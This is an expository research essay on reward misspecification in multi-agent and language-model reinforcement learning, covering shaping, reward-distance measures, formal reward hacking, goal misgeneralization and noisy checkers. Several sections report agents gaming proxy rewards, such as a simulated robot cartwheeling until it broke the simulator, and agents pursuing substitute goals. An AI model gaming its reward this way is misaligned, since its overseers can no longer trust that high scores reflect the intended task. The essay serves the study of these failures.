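E is the other players' average lead over this one, counting zero for anyone who isn't ahead. G is this player's average lead over the others, counting zero for anyone who isn't behind. The weights α and β set how much E and G lower the reward. Hughes and colleagues compare the aversion to being behind to envy, and the aversion to being ahead to guilt. In the prisoner's dilemma, exploiting a cooperator is worth 5 − 5β and mutual cooperation is worth 3, so cooperating with a cooperator is better once β exceeds 0.4. Defecting is still better against a defector. With β above 0.4, the reward therefore favours copying the partner, as the matching reward does, but it also puts mutual cooperation above mutual defection.

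In longer games, players receive payoffs at different moments, so Hughes and colleagues compared running totals in which older payoffs gradually fade. They tested the reward in two games for five players. In Cleanup, apples grow only if somebody leaves the orchard to clear waste from the water supply. Groups of "guilty" agents solved this, with two members cleaning regularly. In Harvest, apples grow back more slowly where few remain, and never grow back in a patch that players have stripped bare. A single "envious" agent could keep the others from overpicking by fining them. Each fine took 1 from its own reward and 50 from the offender's.

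The fines used up so much of the group's reward that Hughes and colleagues call this form of cooperation grossly inefficient. In a separate two-player game, envious agents pressed a button that destroyed a richer player's apples, even though they gained no apples by doing so. The formula rewards equal payoffs, so an agent can increase its reward by making another player poorer. With α at 5, a value from the paper's most successful setting, an outcome of 1 each is worth 1 to the agent, while an outcome of 3 for itself and 6 for the other player is worth −12.

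Hughes and colleagues also found that the inequity part of the reward stopped helping when they delayed it. So two rewards that penalize the same inequality may teach different behaviour if they arrive at different times.

The reward in Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, has no term for anybody's welfare. It adds to the agent's own payoff a bonus for affecting what others do:

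$$c_k = \sum_{j\neq k} D_{KL}\big[\,p(a_j \mid a_k, s_j)\,\big\|\,p(a_j \mid s_j)\,\big]$$

The first distribution gives the probability that agent j takes each action, given what agent k just did. The second is the average of such distributions over the actions k might have taken instead. D_KL measures how far apart the two are, and is zero if k's choice made no difference.

Suppose the partner cooperates 90% of the time after the agent cooperates and 10% of the time after it defects, and the agent does each half the time. The partner then cooperates 50% of the time on average, and the bonus is about 0.37 whether the agent cooperates or defects. The formula rewards an agent when others respond to it, so an agent can earn the bonus as easily by bullying others as by helping them. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) makes the same point, that the bonus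 applies whether or not the influence benefits anyone.

The influence bonus nevertheless raised the group's total reward in both Cleanup and Harvest. In one Cleanup run, the agent with the bonus moved only when it was going after an apple, so the others could infer from its movement that an apple was nearby, even one they couldn't see. Jaques and colleagues acknowledge that influence need not be cooperative in other environments. They think this problem goes away if agents earn the bonus only through messages, because a listener that trains on its own payoff will learn to ignore messages that don't help it. But a message can help its listener without helping the group, for example by revealing where the last few apples are in Harvest.

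Leibo and colleagues took the opposite approach and measured cooperativeness without rewarding it. They score a whole policy π on some aspect of its behaviour, α(π), and choose two thresholds:

$$\alpha(\pi) < \alpha_c \;\Rightarrow\; \text{cooperating}, \qquad \alpha(\pi) > \alpha_d \;\Rightarrow\; \text{defecting}$$

In the game Gathering, two players collect apples and can fire a beam that temporarily removes the other player. α is how often a policy fires, and policies with intermediate values count as neither cooperative nor defecting. The game is a social dilemma only if mutual cooperation has a higher payoff than mutual defection, being exploited, or an even chance of exploiting or being exploited, and players still have some reason to defect.

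This measure treats cooperation as a property of policies, but in Gathering it tracks aggression. Agents that trained where apples were plentiful rarely fired, which may show only that they had nothing to fight over. An agent that never fires and eats every apple would also count as cooperative. If someone applied the same measure to fines in Harvest, the envious agent that kept the apples growing would count as a defector.

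Hughes and colleagues judge whether their agents cooperated by measures other than the training reward. They report the group's total return, the equality of the players' returns and how late in the game the rewards arrive, because they hold that no single number can adequately describe a group with mixed motives. In Cleanup they also measure how much waste the agents remove. The guilty agents' reward had no term for cleaning, but they learned to clean because it produced apples for the others and so reduced the inequality. A supporter of the second view can say that training selected for lower inequality, and that cooperation was the way to achieve it in this game.

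## How the gap between the described and the computed reward is measured

Hughes and colleagues measured success separately from the training reward. Researchers who study misspecification make the same separation more formally. They write the designers' intention as a reward function, called the true reward, and treat the implemented reward as a proxy for it. The description helps people decide what the true reward should be, and they then compare the two functions.

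A useful measure of the gap between two reward functions has to ignore differences that don't change how they rank policies. Subtracting one function from the other doesn't do this. Rewards of 1 and 1,000 for cooperating are far apart, but they rank policies the same way. Subtraction can also understate a difference that matters, since rewards of 0.001 and −0.001 are close together but rank policies in opposite orders.

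### Different rewards with the same best policies

Suppose the bakery's agent has to negotiate with the florist over their shared van. It can open talks or walk away, and once talks are open it can agree a deal, stall or break off. One programmer rewards only the deal. Another wants to encourage the agent along the way, and uses potential-based shaping, a method that Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell published in 1999. The programmer gives each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and changes the reward to

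$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where s′ is the next state and γ is the discount. Let γ be 0.9, and let the potential be 0.5 while talks are open and 0 otherwise.

| Step | Deal reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Open talks | 0 | 0.45 |
| Agree a deal | 1 | 0.50 |
| Stall | 0 | −0.05 |
| Break off talks | 0 | −0.50 |

The second column gives the same totals as the deal reward, though a reader might describe it as a reward for being willing to talk. In the second column, opening talks and then agreeing is worth 0.45 + 0.9 × 0.50 = 0.9, and opening talks and then breaking off is worth 0.45 − 0.9 × 0.50 = 0. Stalling forever is also worth 0, because the small penalties eventually cancel the 0.45.

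Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, explain why this works. Each potential is added once and subtracted once in the sum, so everything cancels except the potential of the starting state, which the agent can't influence. They also report a converse from the 1999 paper, that any other addition to the reward will make a completely different set of policies optimal for some reward and some environment. A plain bonus of 0.2 for every step that leaves talks open is such an addition. With this bonus, agreeing promptly is worth 0.2 + 0.9 = 1.1 and stalling for ever is worth 2.

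In REINFORCE, the potential acts as a baseline. It lowers the return from each state by Φ(s), whatever the agent does next, so it can change the noise in the updates but not their average.

Few designers seem to take this precaution. Knox's *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems* reports on a review of 19 papers that used reinforcement learning for autonomous driving. Thirteen of them rewarded behaviour that was only a means to good driving, such as staying near the centre of the lane. Knox and his co-workers examined eight of those 13 closely. None of the eight used a recognised safe method of shaping the reward, and only two acknowledged that they were shaping it.

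According to *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023), two rewards rank all policies in the same order in a given environment exactly when some combination of potential shaping, multiplication by a positive number, and S′-redistribution can turn one into the other. S′-redistribution moves reward between the possible results of an action while keeping the action's average reward the same.

For example, suppose half the partners in the prisoner's dilemma cooperate and the agent can't tell which. A reward for well-placed trust gives 3 when both players cooperate, −1 when the agent cooperates with a defector, and 0 when the agent defects. Cooperating then earns 1 on average, the same as under the own-move reward, so the two rewards rank all policies the same way. But if only one partner in ten cooperates, cooperating earns an average of 0.3 − 0.9 = −0.6 under the trust reward and still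 earns 1 under the own-move reward.

So two very different descriptions can apply to rewards that have the same optimal policies. Whether that difference matters may depend on who the partners are.

### What behaviour reveals about the reward

The same fact limits what anyone can infer about a reward by watching an agent that is good at maximizing it. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out how closely different kinds of evidence could identify a reward with unlimited data. A reward is partially identifiable when the evidence narrows it down to a group of rewards but can't distinguish among them.

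Optimal behaviour reveals relatively little about the reward. An expert who always opens talks and agrees a deal may be maximizing the deal reward, the shaped reward or one three times as large. An expert who sometimes makes mistakes can reveal more, provided that mistakes that lose more reward are rarer in a known way. Under the standard model of such mistakes, the expert's policy identifies the reward up to shaping and redistribution.

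Suppose a person repeatedly chooses the better of two short pieces of behaviour. If the person never errs, the choices reveal only an order. Surprisingly, if the person errs according to the same standard model, the choices identify the reward completely, except on transitions that can't occur. With the model's noise parameter set to 1, a person chooses the better option 73% of the time when it is better by 1 and 95% of the time when it is better by 3, so the error rate shows the size of the difference. These sizes matter wherever chance is involved. For example, a coin toss between outcomes worth 0 and 3 is worth 1.5 on average, which is better than a certain outcome worth 1 but worse than one worth 2, even though the order of the three outcomes is the same in both cases.

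This result is idealized. It requires repeating every comparison enough times to measure the error rates exactly, and Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that real people's mistakes are unlikely to follow the assumed formula.

The remaining ambiguity is harmless when every reward in the group leads to the same outcome, which is often the case for someone who wants an optimal policy in the environment that supplied the data. This no longer holds when the environment changes. In an example from Gleave and colleagues, a user prefers state A to B and B to C, but the agent's learned reward ranks C above B. The agent correctly goes to A until a change makes A unreachable, and then it goes to C instead of B. Skalse and colleagues prove a stronger result for rewards that may depend on the next state. If the data can't rule out redistribution, the learned reward's average for an action could take any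 value wherever the new environment's transition probabilities differ from the old ones.

Good behaviour in training can't show in which sense a reward was "for cooperation", because even unlimited evidence may fit several descriptions equally well.

### When raising the proxy lowers the true reward

Equivalence is a strict standard, and a designer might settle for less. Perhaps the proxy needn't agree with the true reward about everything, as long as improving one never harms the other. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, made this standard precise. Write J₁(π) and J₂(π) for a policy's expected return under two rewards. The pair is hackable, relative to an environment and a set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

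$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

If the matching reward is the proxy, the joint payoff is the true reward, and the partner always defects, then the agent's switch from cooperating to defecting raises the proxy from 0 to 1 and lowers the joint payoff from 5 to 2. This pair of rewards is therefore hackable. If the partner always cooperates, the agent's best move is the same under both rewards, so the pair is unhackable.

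With a mixture of partners, whether an agent can increase its matching reward in a way that lowers the joint payoff depends on whether it can tell the partners apart. Suppose one partner in ten defects. An agent that can't tell them apart can vary only its overall rate of cooperation, and raising that rate increases both the matching reward and the joint payoff. An agent with an input that identifies the defectors can copy each partner. Compared with cooperating every time, copying raises the average matching reward from 0.9 to 1.0 and lowers the average joint payoff from 5.9 to 5.6, even though the two reward functions haven't changed.

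Skalse and colleagues use a cleaning robot to show how easily simple proxies fail. The owner values a clean attic, bedroom and kitchen at 1 each. If the proxy gives 1 for the attic only, the robot can raise its score by cleaning the attic instead of the bedroom and kitchen, which halves the value to the owner. With a proxy that gives 1 each for the attic and bedroom, raising the score never lowers the value to the owner, as long as the robot doesn't leave to chance whether it cleans a room.

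That second result reverses if the robot can act at random. A robot that cleans only the kitchen scores 0 on the proxy and is worth 1 to its owner. A robot that flips a coin to decide whether to clean the attic, and does nothing else, scores 0.5 on the proxy and is worth 0.5 to its owner. Switching from the first robot to the second therefore raises the proxy but lowers the true reward.

This is an instance of the paper's main theorem. Over the set of all policies, including random ones, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank every policy in the same order or if one of them gives every policy the same return. To get a policy's expected return, we multiply the reward for each state and action by how often the policy takes that action in that state, then add up the results. Policies that tie under a given reward therefore lie on straight lines or flat surfaces in the space of these frequencies.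 If two rewards have different surfaces, the surfaces cross, and between them there is a direction in which the return under one reward rises and the return under the other falls.

Together, the theorem and the condition for equivalence imply that the only unhackable proxies are rewards that treat all policies alike and rescaled, shaped or redistributed versions of the true reward. Considering only policies that already do well on the proxy, or only nearly deterministic ones, doesn't help, because both sets still let policies vary in every direction. To use any other proxy safely, the designer has to restrict the agent to a suitable limited set of policies. If that set is finite and its policies differ in how often they take each action in each state, there is always an unhackable proxy that is neither equivalent to the true reward nor constant across policies.

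A hackable reward won't necessarily be hacked in training, though. The definition counts any pair of policies that the two rewards rank in opposite orders, however unlikely training is to find them and however small the loss. Skalse and colleagues admit that the definition is arguably too strict. For example, a dishwashing robot that solved climate change would have a low proxy reward and a high true reward, but nobody worries that training will miss this policy. In the coin example, a robot that fully maximizes the proxy always cleans the attic and the bedroom, which gives its owner at least two thirds of the possible value.

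*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) shows that its repaired proxy is unhackable relative to only two policies, a given reference policy and the policy that is optimal for the proxy. This means that moving from the reference policy to the proxy-optimal one cannot lower the true reward. The result does not cover the policies that training passes through between them.

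Skalse and colleagues recount that in 2022 Pan and co-workers built proxy rewards by hand for several environments, trained agents on them, and found reward hacking in 5 of 9 settings. In some runs the proxy and the true reward rose together at first, then the true reward suddenly collapsed while the proxy kept climbing. A designer who had stopped such a run early would have thought the proxy was fine. Better optimization can also change behaviour abruptly. In 2021, Zhang and co-workers found that a simulated running robot had learned to cartwheel, and scored so far above earlier results that it broke the simulator. These were small simulated tasks, and researchers chose the proxies behind the 5 of 9 figure in order to study hacking, so it doesn't estimate how often ordinary rewards fail.

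### Measuring a distance between rewards

A computed reward is either hackable or not, and when all policies are considered, it nearly always is. Measuring its distance from the described reward can distinguish a slightly wrong reward from a badly wrong one.

Gleave and colleagues proposed the Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison, or EPIC. It first converts each reward into a standard form in which any potential shaping cancels out. It then takes the correlation ρ between the two standard forms over a chosen distribution of transitions, called the coverage distribution, and turns it into a distance:

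$$D = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

The distance is 0 for rewards that differ only in shaping and scale, and 1 for exact opposites. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma where the agent can't see its partner's move in advance, the first step only subtracts a constant. With equal weight on all four outcomes, the three rewards called "cooperation" compare as follows.

| Pair of rewards | Correlation | EPIC distance |
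|---|---|---|
| Own-move and joint-payoff | 0.67 | 0.41 |
| Own-move and matching | 0 | 0.71 |
| Matching and joint-payoff | −0.33 | 0.82 |

These numbers depend on the coverage distribution. The distance between the matching and joint-payoff rewards drops from 0.82 to 0.58 if nine in ten partners in the distribution cooperate, and to 0 if all of them do.

Gleave and colleagues prove that a small EPIC distance limits regret, which is the return lost by following the policy that is optimal for the wrong reward. The limit holds even in untested environments, provided that the coverage distribution includes the transitions that the optimal policies would meet there. But the limit can be very loose, so it is informative mainly when the distance is close to zero. For the matching and joint-payoff rewards with a defecting partner, the actual loss is 3, but the formula allows a loss of more than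 200 in a game where the joint payoff ranges only from 2 to 6.

A large distance between two rewards does not guarantee regret, because the agent may be unable to do harm in its environment. If the next state is random regardless of the agent's action, and the reward depends only on that state, every policy has the same expected reward and the regret is zero for any pair of rewards.

EPIC's use of transitions that never occurred in training is also a problem when the reward is itself a trained model. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) argues that EPIC then evaluates the model outside its training distribution, where its values are inaccurate.

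STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison) takes the environment into account. It removes shaping and redistribution, divides each result by its size so that scale no longer matters, and measures the distance between the results. Skalse and colleagues prove that this distance gives both an upper and a lower bound on worst-case regret for any pair of policies, not just optimal ones. They also show that EPIC provides neither bound on regret as they define it. Any other measure with both bounds must agree with STARC up to constant factors.

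In the one-round game, the STARC distance between the matching and joint-payoff rewards, computed with Euclidean length, is 0 if the partner always cooperates and 2, the largest possible value, if the partner always defects. EPIC with equal weights gives 0.82 in both cases because it compares the rewards over all four outcomes, including those the partner's choice rules out.

EPIC with a broad coverage distribution resembles the counterfactual account of what a reward is about, because it measures differences that can't show up in training. STARC is closer to the covariation account, because it measures the difference in a particular environment. A designer who expects the agent to have new partners after training has reason to worry about a large EPIC distance even when the STARC distance is zero.

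### Experts who score single steps

These measures compare two reward functions that are already written. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) used a task with a clear measure of success to study how people come to write the wrong reward function.

In the game Hungry Thirsty, an agent moves around a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. It is hungry unless it ate on the previous step, and it can eat only when it isn't thirsty. On each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. The aim is to spend as many of the 200 steps as possible not hungry. A designer sets the reward for each of the four combinations of hunger and thirst.

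Booth and colleagues gave this task to 30 people with experience of reinforcement learning, mostly graduate students, and let them choose the reward, the learning algorithm and its settings. When food and water were close together, 25 of the 30 rewards had an optimal policy that did as well as the intended one, but only 14 did when food and water were in opposite corners. So 53% of the participants wrote a reward that failed to specify the task in at least one layout, although they knew exactly what the task was.

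The most common cause was that 83% of them judged how good each situation was and gave it a matching number. One participant reasoned that being neither hungry nor thirsty was best, so it should get 1, and that being both was worst, so it should get −1. Being hungry but not thirsty seemed better than being thirsty but not hungry, so the first got 0.3 and the second −0.35. This ranks the situations sensibly, but the learning algorithm adds rewards up, so an agent can collect 0.3 on most steps by standing at the water and drinking. Leaving to find food is risky, because on the longest route in the smaller grid the agent has about a 61% chance of becoming thirsty again before it gets there. The optimal policy for this reward is therefore to keep drinking and never eat.

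Only 30% of participants said anything suggesting they had considered how rewards accumulate. Someone measuring cooperation could easily make the same mistake by scoring each move for how cooperative it looks. Leibo and colleagues instead judge the whole policy.

The study also found that a reward's success depends on the learner. Booth and colleagues tested 5,196 reward functions for the game with different settings of one algorithm, and a reward's rank under one setting barely predicted its rank under another. One reward produced a total score of roughly 5,000 to 20,000 with a discount of 0.99, and roughly 87,000 to 102,000 with a discount of 0.8. This complicates the second view of what a reward does, because changing a single setting can change the result of training on the same reward function. But the study used one simple game and gave participants an hour.

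### Means mistaken for ends

Rewarding the agent for being at the water treats a means of eating as an end in itself. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026; first appeared in 2025) shows that even a slight error of this kind can produce the worst possible result.

The example has three states. The agent normally waits in a common state with reward 0. Each time it tries to leave, it has a small probability ε of reaching an instrumental goal, which has reward −1. From there it can stay or move on to the terminal goal, which has a large reward M and sends it back to the common state. The best policy is to always move on, and the worst is to stay at the instrumental goal, which averages −1 per step.

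The instrumental goal has a low reward but a high value, because from there the agent can reach the terminal goal at once. Marklund and colleagues consider a proxy that mixes the two:

$$\hat r = (1-\beta)\,r + \beta V_*$$

Here r is the true reward, V is the value of a state under the best policy, and β is the degree of mixing. They prove that for any fixed β, however small, the policy that maximizes the proxy is the worst one if M is large enough and ε is small enough.

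When M = 100 and ε = 0.01, the values of the three states are 0, 97.1 and 99.0, up to a constant that makes no difference. With β at 0.05, the proxy rewards are 0, 3.9 and 100.0, while the true rewards are 0, −1 and 100. Staying at the instrumental goal earns 3.9 per step under the proxy. The policy that is best under the true reward earns only about 1.0 under the proxy, because it spends most of its time waiting. An agent that maximizes the proxy therefore stays at the instrumental goal and averages −1 in true reward, when it could have averaged 0.97. A β of just over 0.02 is enough to cause this.

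The proxy and the true reward have a correlation of 0.999 across the three states, so a reviewer comparing them state by state would see hardly any difference. The damage occurs because the agent can collect the small error more often than the large reward.

A negotiating agent that gets a bonus for every step of courteous discussion has a reason to keep the discussion going. Potential-based shaping removes that reason by rewarding changes in value between states, so without discounting, an agent gets no bonus for staying in one state. When the discussion ends, the negotiating agent loses the same amount it gained from it.

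The mixing may also arise unintentionally. People comparing two short pieces of behaviour probably consider where each one is leading, but the standard method for learning a reward from their choices assumes they consider only the rewards within each piece. Marklund and colleagues prove that if people look ahead in this way, and the comparisons are between single steps and cover all the states, the method learns the value function itself, apart from a constant. In the longer version of the paper, they point to an agent that Ibarz and co-workers trained in 2018 to play the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* with a learned reward. The agent climbed to the top of a ladder on the way to a key and stayed there.

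The theorem about slight mixing covers only the three-state example. Marklund and colleagues expect trouble when the most rewarding states are hard to revisit and a state leading to them is easy to occupy, but they leave the general proof to future work. They also think real learned rewards are unlikely to be an exact mixture of reward and value.

### If the word doesn't determine a true reward

All of these results start from a true reward. In Hungry Thirsty, that reward counts the steps without hunger. But "cooperation" has several meanings, and no step-by-step reward can capture some of them. If the word doesn't specify one reward function, there is no definite gap between it and the proxy to measure. Booth and colleagues concede that their method would not readily apply where the true measure is hard to specify, and Gleave and colleagues say that comparison with a true reward is rarely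 possible outside benchmarks.

Gleave and colleagues suggest comparing learned rewards with each other and trusting the largest cluster, since several methods arrived at similar results. Their agreement is weak evidence if the methods share a mistake, such as treating value as reward.

Knox's better method is to test a reward only on comparisons that everyone concerned agrees about. For example, people can agree that a car that stays parked is better than one that crashes halfway to its destination, even without a complete theory of good driving. Yet a reward of 1 for each stretch of progress and −1 for a crash gives 3 to a car that covers four stretches and then crashes, and 0 to the parked car. Of the nine published driving rewards that Knox and his co-workers could test this way, seven scored the crashing car higher than the parked one.

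The same test works for "cooperation". Mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma is more cooperative than mutual defection on any usual meaning of the word. The matching reward scores them equally, so it fails the test even if no one has defined "cooperation". The own-move and joint-payoff rewards both pass, but they conflict in the common-pot game when the multiplier is 0.5. Measurement can't settle which is right in that case, so the designers have to decide what they want. Until they do, they can treat each serious candidate as the true reward in turn. If a proxy does badly against all of them, it is misspecified whichever one the designers choose. If it does well against only some, they still have to decide between those candidates and the others.

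The test works even when the designers' intention can't be written as a reward function. For example, no reward that scores each day separately can capture the fair ways of sharing the van, but designers who agree on what is fair can still find such a reward's mistakes by adding up the returns.

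## Which property the trained policy takes up

A reward can pass all of these tests and still teach something other than cooperation, because a policy that relies on a property that always accompanies cooperation will do just as well in training. Which property the policy picks up therefore also depends on what it had already learned and how the algorithm updates it. Experimenters can separate these influences by changing one at a time.

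### Goals that coincide in training

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs from the left of each level past enemies and obstacles to a coin. The only reward was 10 for reaching the coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so an agent that ran to the end got as much reward as one that looked for the coin. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent still dodged the obstacles skilfully, but it generally ran past the coin to the end.

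The code checked for the coin and ignored the character's position, so in Sober's terms training selected for collecting coins. The policy still learned to run right. This is a problem for any version of the second view in which a policy takes up whatever property the reward selects for.

Langosco and colleagues count such a failure as goal misgeneralization only if the agent still acts capably and appears to optimize a different reward. An agent that has lost its skills would also earn little, so they needed a way to tell the two failures apart. They compare two explanations of the agent's path τ:

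$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)=\sum_{R} p(\tau \mid R)\,\eta(R), \qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)=\sum_{d} p(\tau \mid d)\,\eta(d)$$

The left-hand formula gives the probability of the path if the agent is pursuing some goal R, averaged over possible goals weighted by their prior plausibility η. The right-hand formula does the same for fixed rules d that need not serve any goal. On a small grid, comparing the two gave a 99.99% probability that a policy heading for the goal's old location was pursuing a goal, and a 7% probability that a policy that got stuck when its starting point changed was doing so. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

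Raw scores in CoinRun can be misleading because an agent that runs right will often hit the coin by accident. *CoinRun* (2023) describes a similar agent that got the coin in 59.13% of test levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The paper suggests that the trained agent's small lead may come from its skill at avoiding monsters and lava, since it didn't seek out the coin and kept going after passing it.

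"Run right" is only one description of what the agent learned. Each training level also ended in a wall, so the agent might have been heading for that. Langosco and colleagues tested this by making the wall permeable, and the agent went straight through it all 114 times it got there. Training also produced a second network, the critic, whose estimates of future reward are used to update the policy. The critic gave its highest values to positions next to the wall, and whether a coin was present made no discernible difference. Although both networks were trained in the same run on the same reward, the policy learned to go right, the critic learned to value the wall, and neither learned about the coin. The reward can't explain the difference between the two networks, which must come from how they learn.

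In a maze game, the researchers rewarded agents for reaching a yellow line, then had them choose between a yellow gem and a red line. Excluding cases where the red line blocked the way, the agents went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials. Colour and shape had predicted the reward equally well in training, and this kind of network is evidently biased towards colour. Choosing the gem would be a mistake only if the designers had wanted lines, which their reward code didn't specify.

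In another game, the two possible goals, collecting keys and opening chests, did not coincide perfectly. Agents earned reward by opening chests, and each chest used up one key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so agents were usually short of keys. When the researchers reversed the proportions, agents went out of their way to collect every key before opening the last chests, although half the keys were useless and the detour lowered their discounted return. Some even tried to collect the keys already in their inventory, which the game displayed in a corner of the screen. Langosco and colleagues suggest that agents favour substitute goals that are simpler than the intended one or that come up more often. An agent finds a key sooner than it opens a chest, so finding keys gives it more frequent evidence of progress.

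Changing the training levels can break such ties. In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in just 2% of levels greatly reduced the problem. If an agent that runs right hits a randomly placed coin half the time, it misses the reward in 1% of all levels, so its average reward is only 1% lower than that of an agent that always gets the coin. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that agents trained with coins anywhere in the last 20% of the level could later find them anywhere in the level.

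Some ties are harder to break. In a maze where cheese always lay in the upper right corner, agents learned to go to the corner. They kept relying on its location when the researchers spread the cheese over a wider area, and stopped only when the area was quite large. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) studied similar games and scored its policies on a substitute goal that it never used in training. Where policies did badly on the true goal, they tended to do well on the substitute, so they had kept their skills but were pursuing a goal that no reward had ever singled out.

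In these games, the tracked property explains why the policies learned something that works in training. When several properties work equally well, the learner's tendencies explain which one the policy learns. If one property works slightly better, the policy can learn either that one or the one the learner's tendencies favor.

### Moral rewards for a language model

Unlike a game-playing network, a language model has been trained on a great deal of text about cooperation before reinforcement learning starts. If it is then rewarded for cooperating, it might connect the reward with the concept it already has and apply that concept in new situations. Tennant and colleagues hoped for something like this when they trained Gemma2-2b-it, a small model from Google, on the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

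The study compared four rewards, using the same prompt for each. The first was the player's own payoff. The second, called Utilitarian, was the sum of both players' payoffs. The third, called Deontological, enforced a norm against defecting on a partner who had just cooperated. It subtracted 3 points for breaking the norm and gave 0 for every other legal move. The fourth combined that penalty with the player's own payoff. In the main experiments, the partner played tit-for-tat.

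The prompt asked the model which action it would take "to achieve the highest possible score in points". The Utilitarian reward tracked a different aim, and the model trained on it learned to cooperate despite the prompt. The model trained on the selfish reward learned to defect. Since both runs used the same model, prompt and partner, and training rescaled the rewards, the difference between the policies is good evidence that the property a reward tracks affects what the model learns.

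The selfish result also shows the limits of that explanation. Steady defection against tit-for-tat earns about 1 point a round, while steady cooperation earns 3, so rewarding the model for points taught it to play in a way that earned fewer of them. One would expect this if each update credited a move only with the payoff from its own round, where defecting always earns one point more than cooperating. In that case, the algorithm, not the reward function, explains why the model learned to defect.

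Tennant and colleagues then tested the trained models in four other games with the same format but different payoffs, against partners who moved at random. The Deontological model almost never defected after a partner cooperated, but mostly defected after a partner defected. The Utilitarian model cooperated nearly all the time, whatever the partner did. During training, both models had learned to mostly cooperate, so the difference between the two rewards became clear only with partners who behaved unpredictably.

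In one of the new games, Defective Coordination, the highest joint payoff requires defection. The Utilitarian model kept cooperating and did especially badly by the standard it was trained on. It had evidently learned to choose the cooperative move rather than to raise the sum of payoffs, which would make this a case of goal misgeneralization in a language model. Tennant and colleagues give this explanation, since mutual cooperation had always been best in training, but they also consider that the model may have been unable to take its partner's previous move into account.

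*MoralReason* (2025) objects that the length of training and the similarity between the training and test games make it hard to prove that the model generalized. This criticism is fair for the successes, because a model that repeats an old habit in a similar game may look principled. It applies less to the failure in Defective Coordination, which happened because the new game differed from the old one in the respect that mattered.

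The model might even have formed a habit of picking a particular label, because the prompt called the moves "action1" and "action2", and "action1" always meant cooperation in the main training runs. Tennant and colleagues found that reversing the labels before training made little difference to learning. They also got the same pattern of results with new labels in the test games, "action3" for cooperation and "action4" for defection. But when they kept the old labels and swapped their meanings at test time, the model's behaviour changed. They conclude that it had learned what the two labels meant in training and couldn't reason about them in reverse.

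The new labels also kept the old order, with cooperation as the lower number. A model that had learned to choose the lower-numbered option would pass that test and fail the swap, as this one did. Such a rule can't fully explain the behavior of the Deontological model, which responded to its partner's last move. It could still explain the behavior of the Utilitarian model, which cooperated almost regardless of anything else in the prompt.

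The researchers also gave the trained models unrelated prompts with the same two labels but no payoff table. The models often chose as they had in the prisoner's dilemma, especially if the prompt mentioned a game or someone's previous action. Tennant and colleagues say these choices are consistent with the learned moral values. But one would also expect them from a model that had learned to prefer certain labels, since neither label means cooperation without payoffs.

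The reward was correlated with cooperation, the joint payoff and the label, and the tests indicate that the label influenced the policy. An experimenter could separate the three by randomly changing which label means cooperation during training and including games where defecting raises the joint payoff. Randomly placing the coins in CoinRun served the same purpose.

### A collective reward that agents fail to learn from

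The agents discussed so far learned something that earned reward in training. *The challenge of hidden gifts in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Malenfant and Richards) describes agents that did not, even though their reward clearly favoured cooperation.

Two agents move around a small grid, and each has its own locked door. An agent earns 0.5 for opening its door, and each agent earns another 1 once both doors are open. There is only one key, so the first agent to use it must drop it for the other. An agent sees only the nine squares around it and can't tell whether the other agent left the key it finds. The researchers call this a hidden gift, and compare it to a neighbour leaving you a parking space without your knowing.

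An agent that has opened its door has no further use for the key, so nothing in the task discourages it from dropping the key for another agent. Yet after training, every algorithm tested, including several designed for cooperation, earned the collective reward less often than agents that moved at random. With many of these algorithms, the agents stopped dropping the key altogether.

The average update suggests why learning can be so slow. Suppose an agent that has opened its door drops the key with probability p, and the other agent then finds it and opens the second door with probability q. With the one-parameter policy, a reward of 1 and a learning rate of 1, the average update towards dropping the key is

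$$p(1-p)\,q$$

At p = 0.5 this is 0.25 if the partner always uses the gift, but only 0.005 if the partner uses it 2% of the time. A reward can therefore depend on cooperation exactly as described and still give the learner almost no push towards cooperating. The partner is also learning, so q changes during training. An agent that drops the key before using it also gives up its own reward.

Malenfant and Richards told the agents whether their door was open and whether they held the key, but the agents still did worse than chance. The researchers then added each agent's last action to its input. Because the agents had memory, they could now know, when the collective reward arrived, that they had dropped the key earlier. With this change, agents trained by a plain policy gradient learned to share the key and did much better than chance, though their success varied a lot. The three other algorithms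 the researchers tested with this input, including a version of PPO, still failed.

The reward function was the same in the failures and the success, so the difference came from the agent's input and the training algorithm. Malenfant and Richards suspect that the clipping in PPO is part of the problem but haven't established it. They tested small networks on a single invented task, and a language model might have learned before this training that one should leave a shared key for others.

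### Rewards with the information removed

If the reward's connection with a property matters, weakening the connection should weaken learning. Training on mathematics allows a simple test, because a program can compare each final answer with an answer key. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, survey 58 studies of what happens when such programs make mistakes. If a checker accepts a fraction ρ⁺ of wrong answers and rejects a fraction ρ⁻ of correct ones, and its errors are otherwise random, the average push towards correct answers is proportional to

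$$J = 1-\rho^{+}-\rho^{-}$$

A perfect checker has J = 1. Reversing 40% of its verdicts gives J = 0.2, and replacing every verdict with a coin toss gives J = 0. J is the same covariance as before, but between reward and correctness instead of reward and cooperation.

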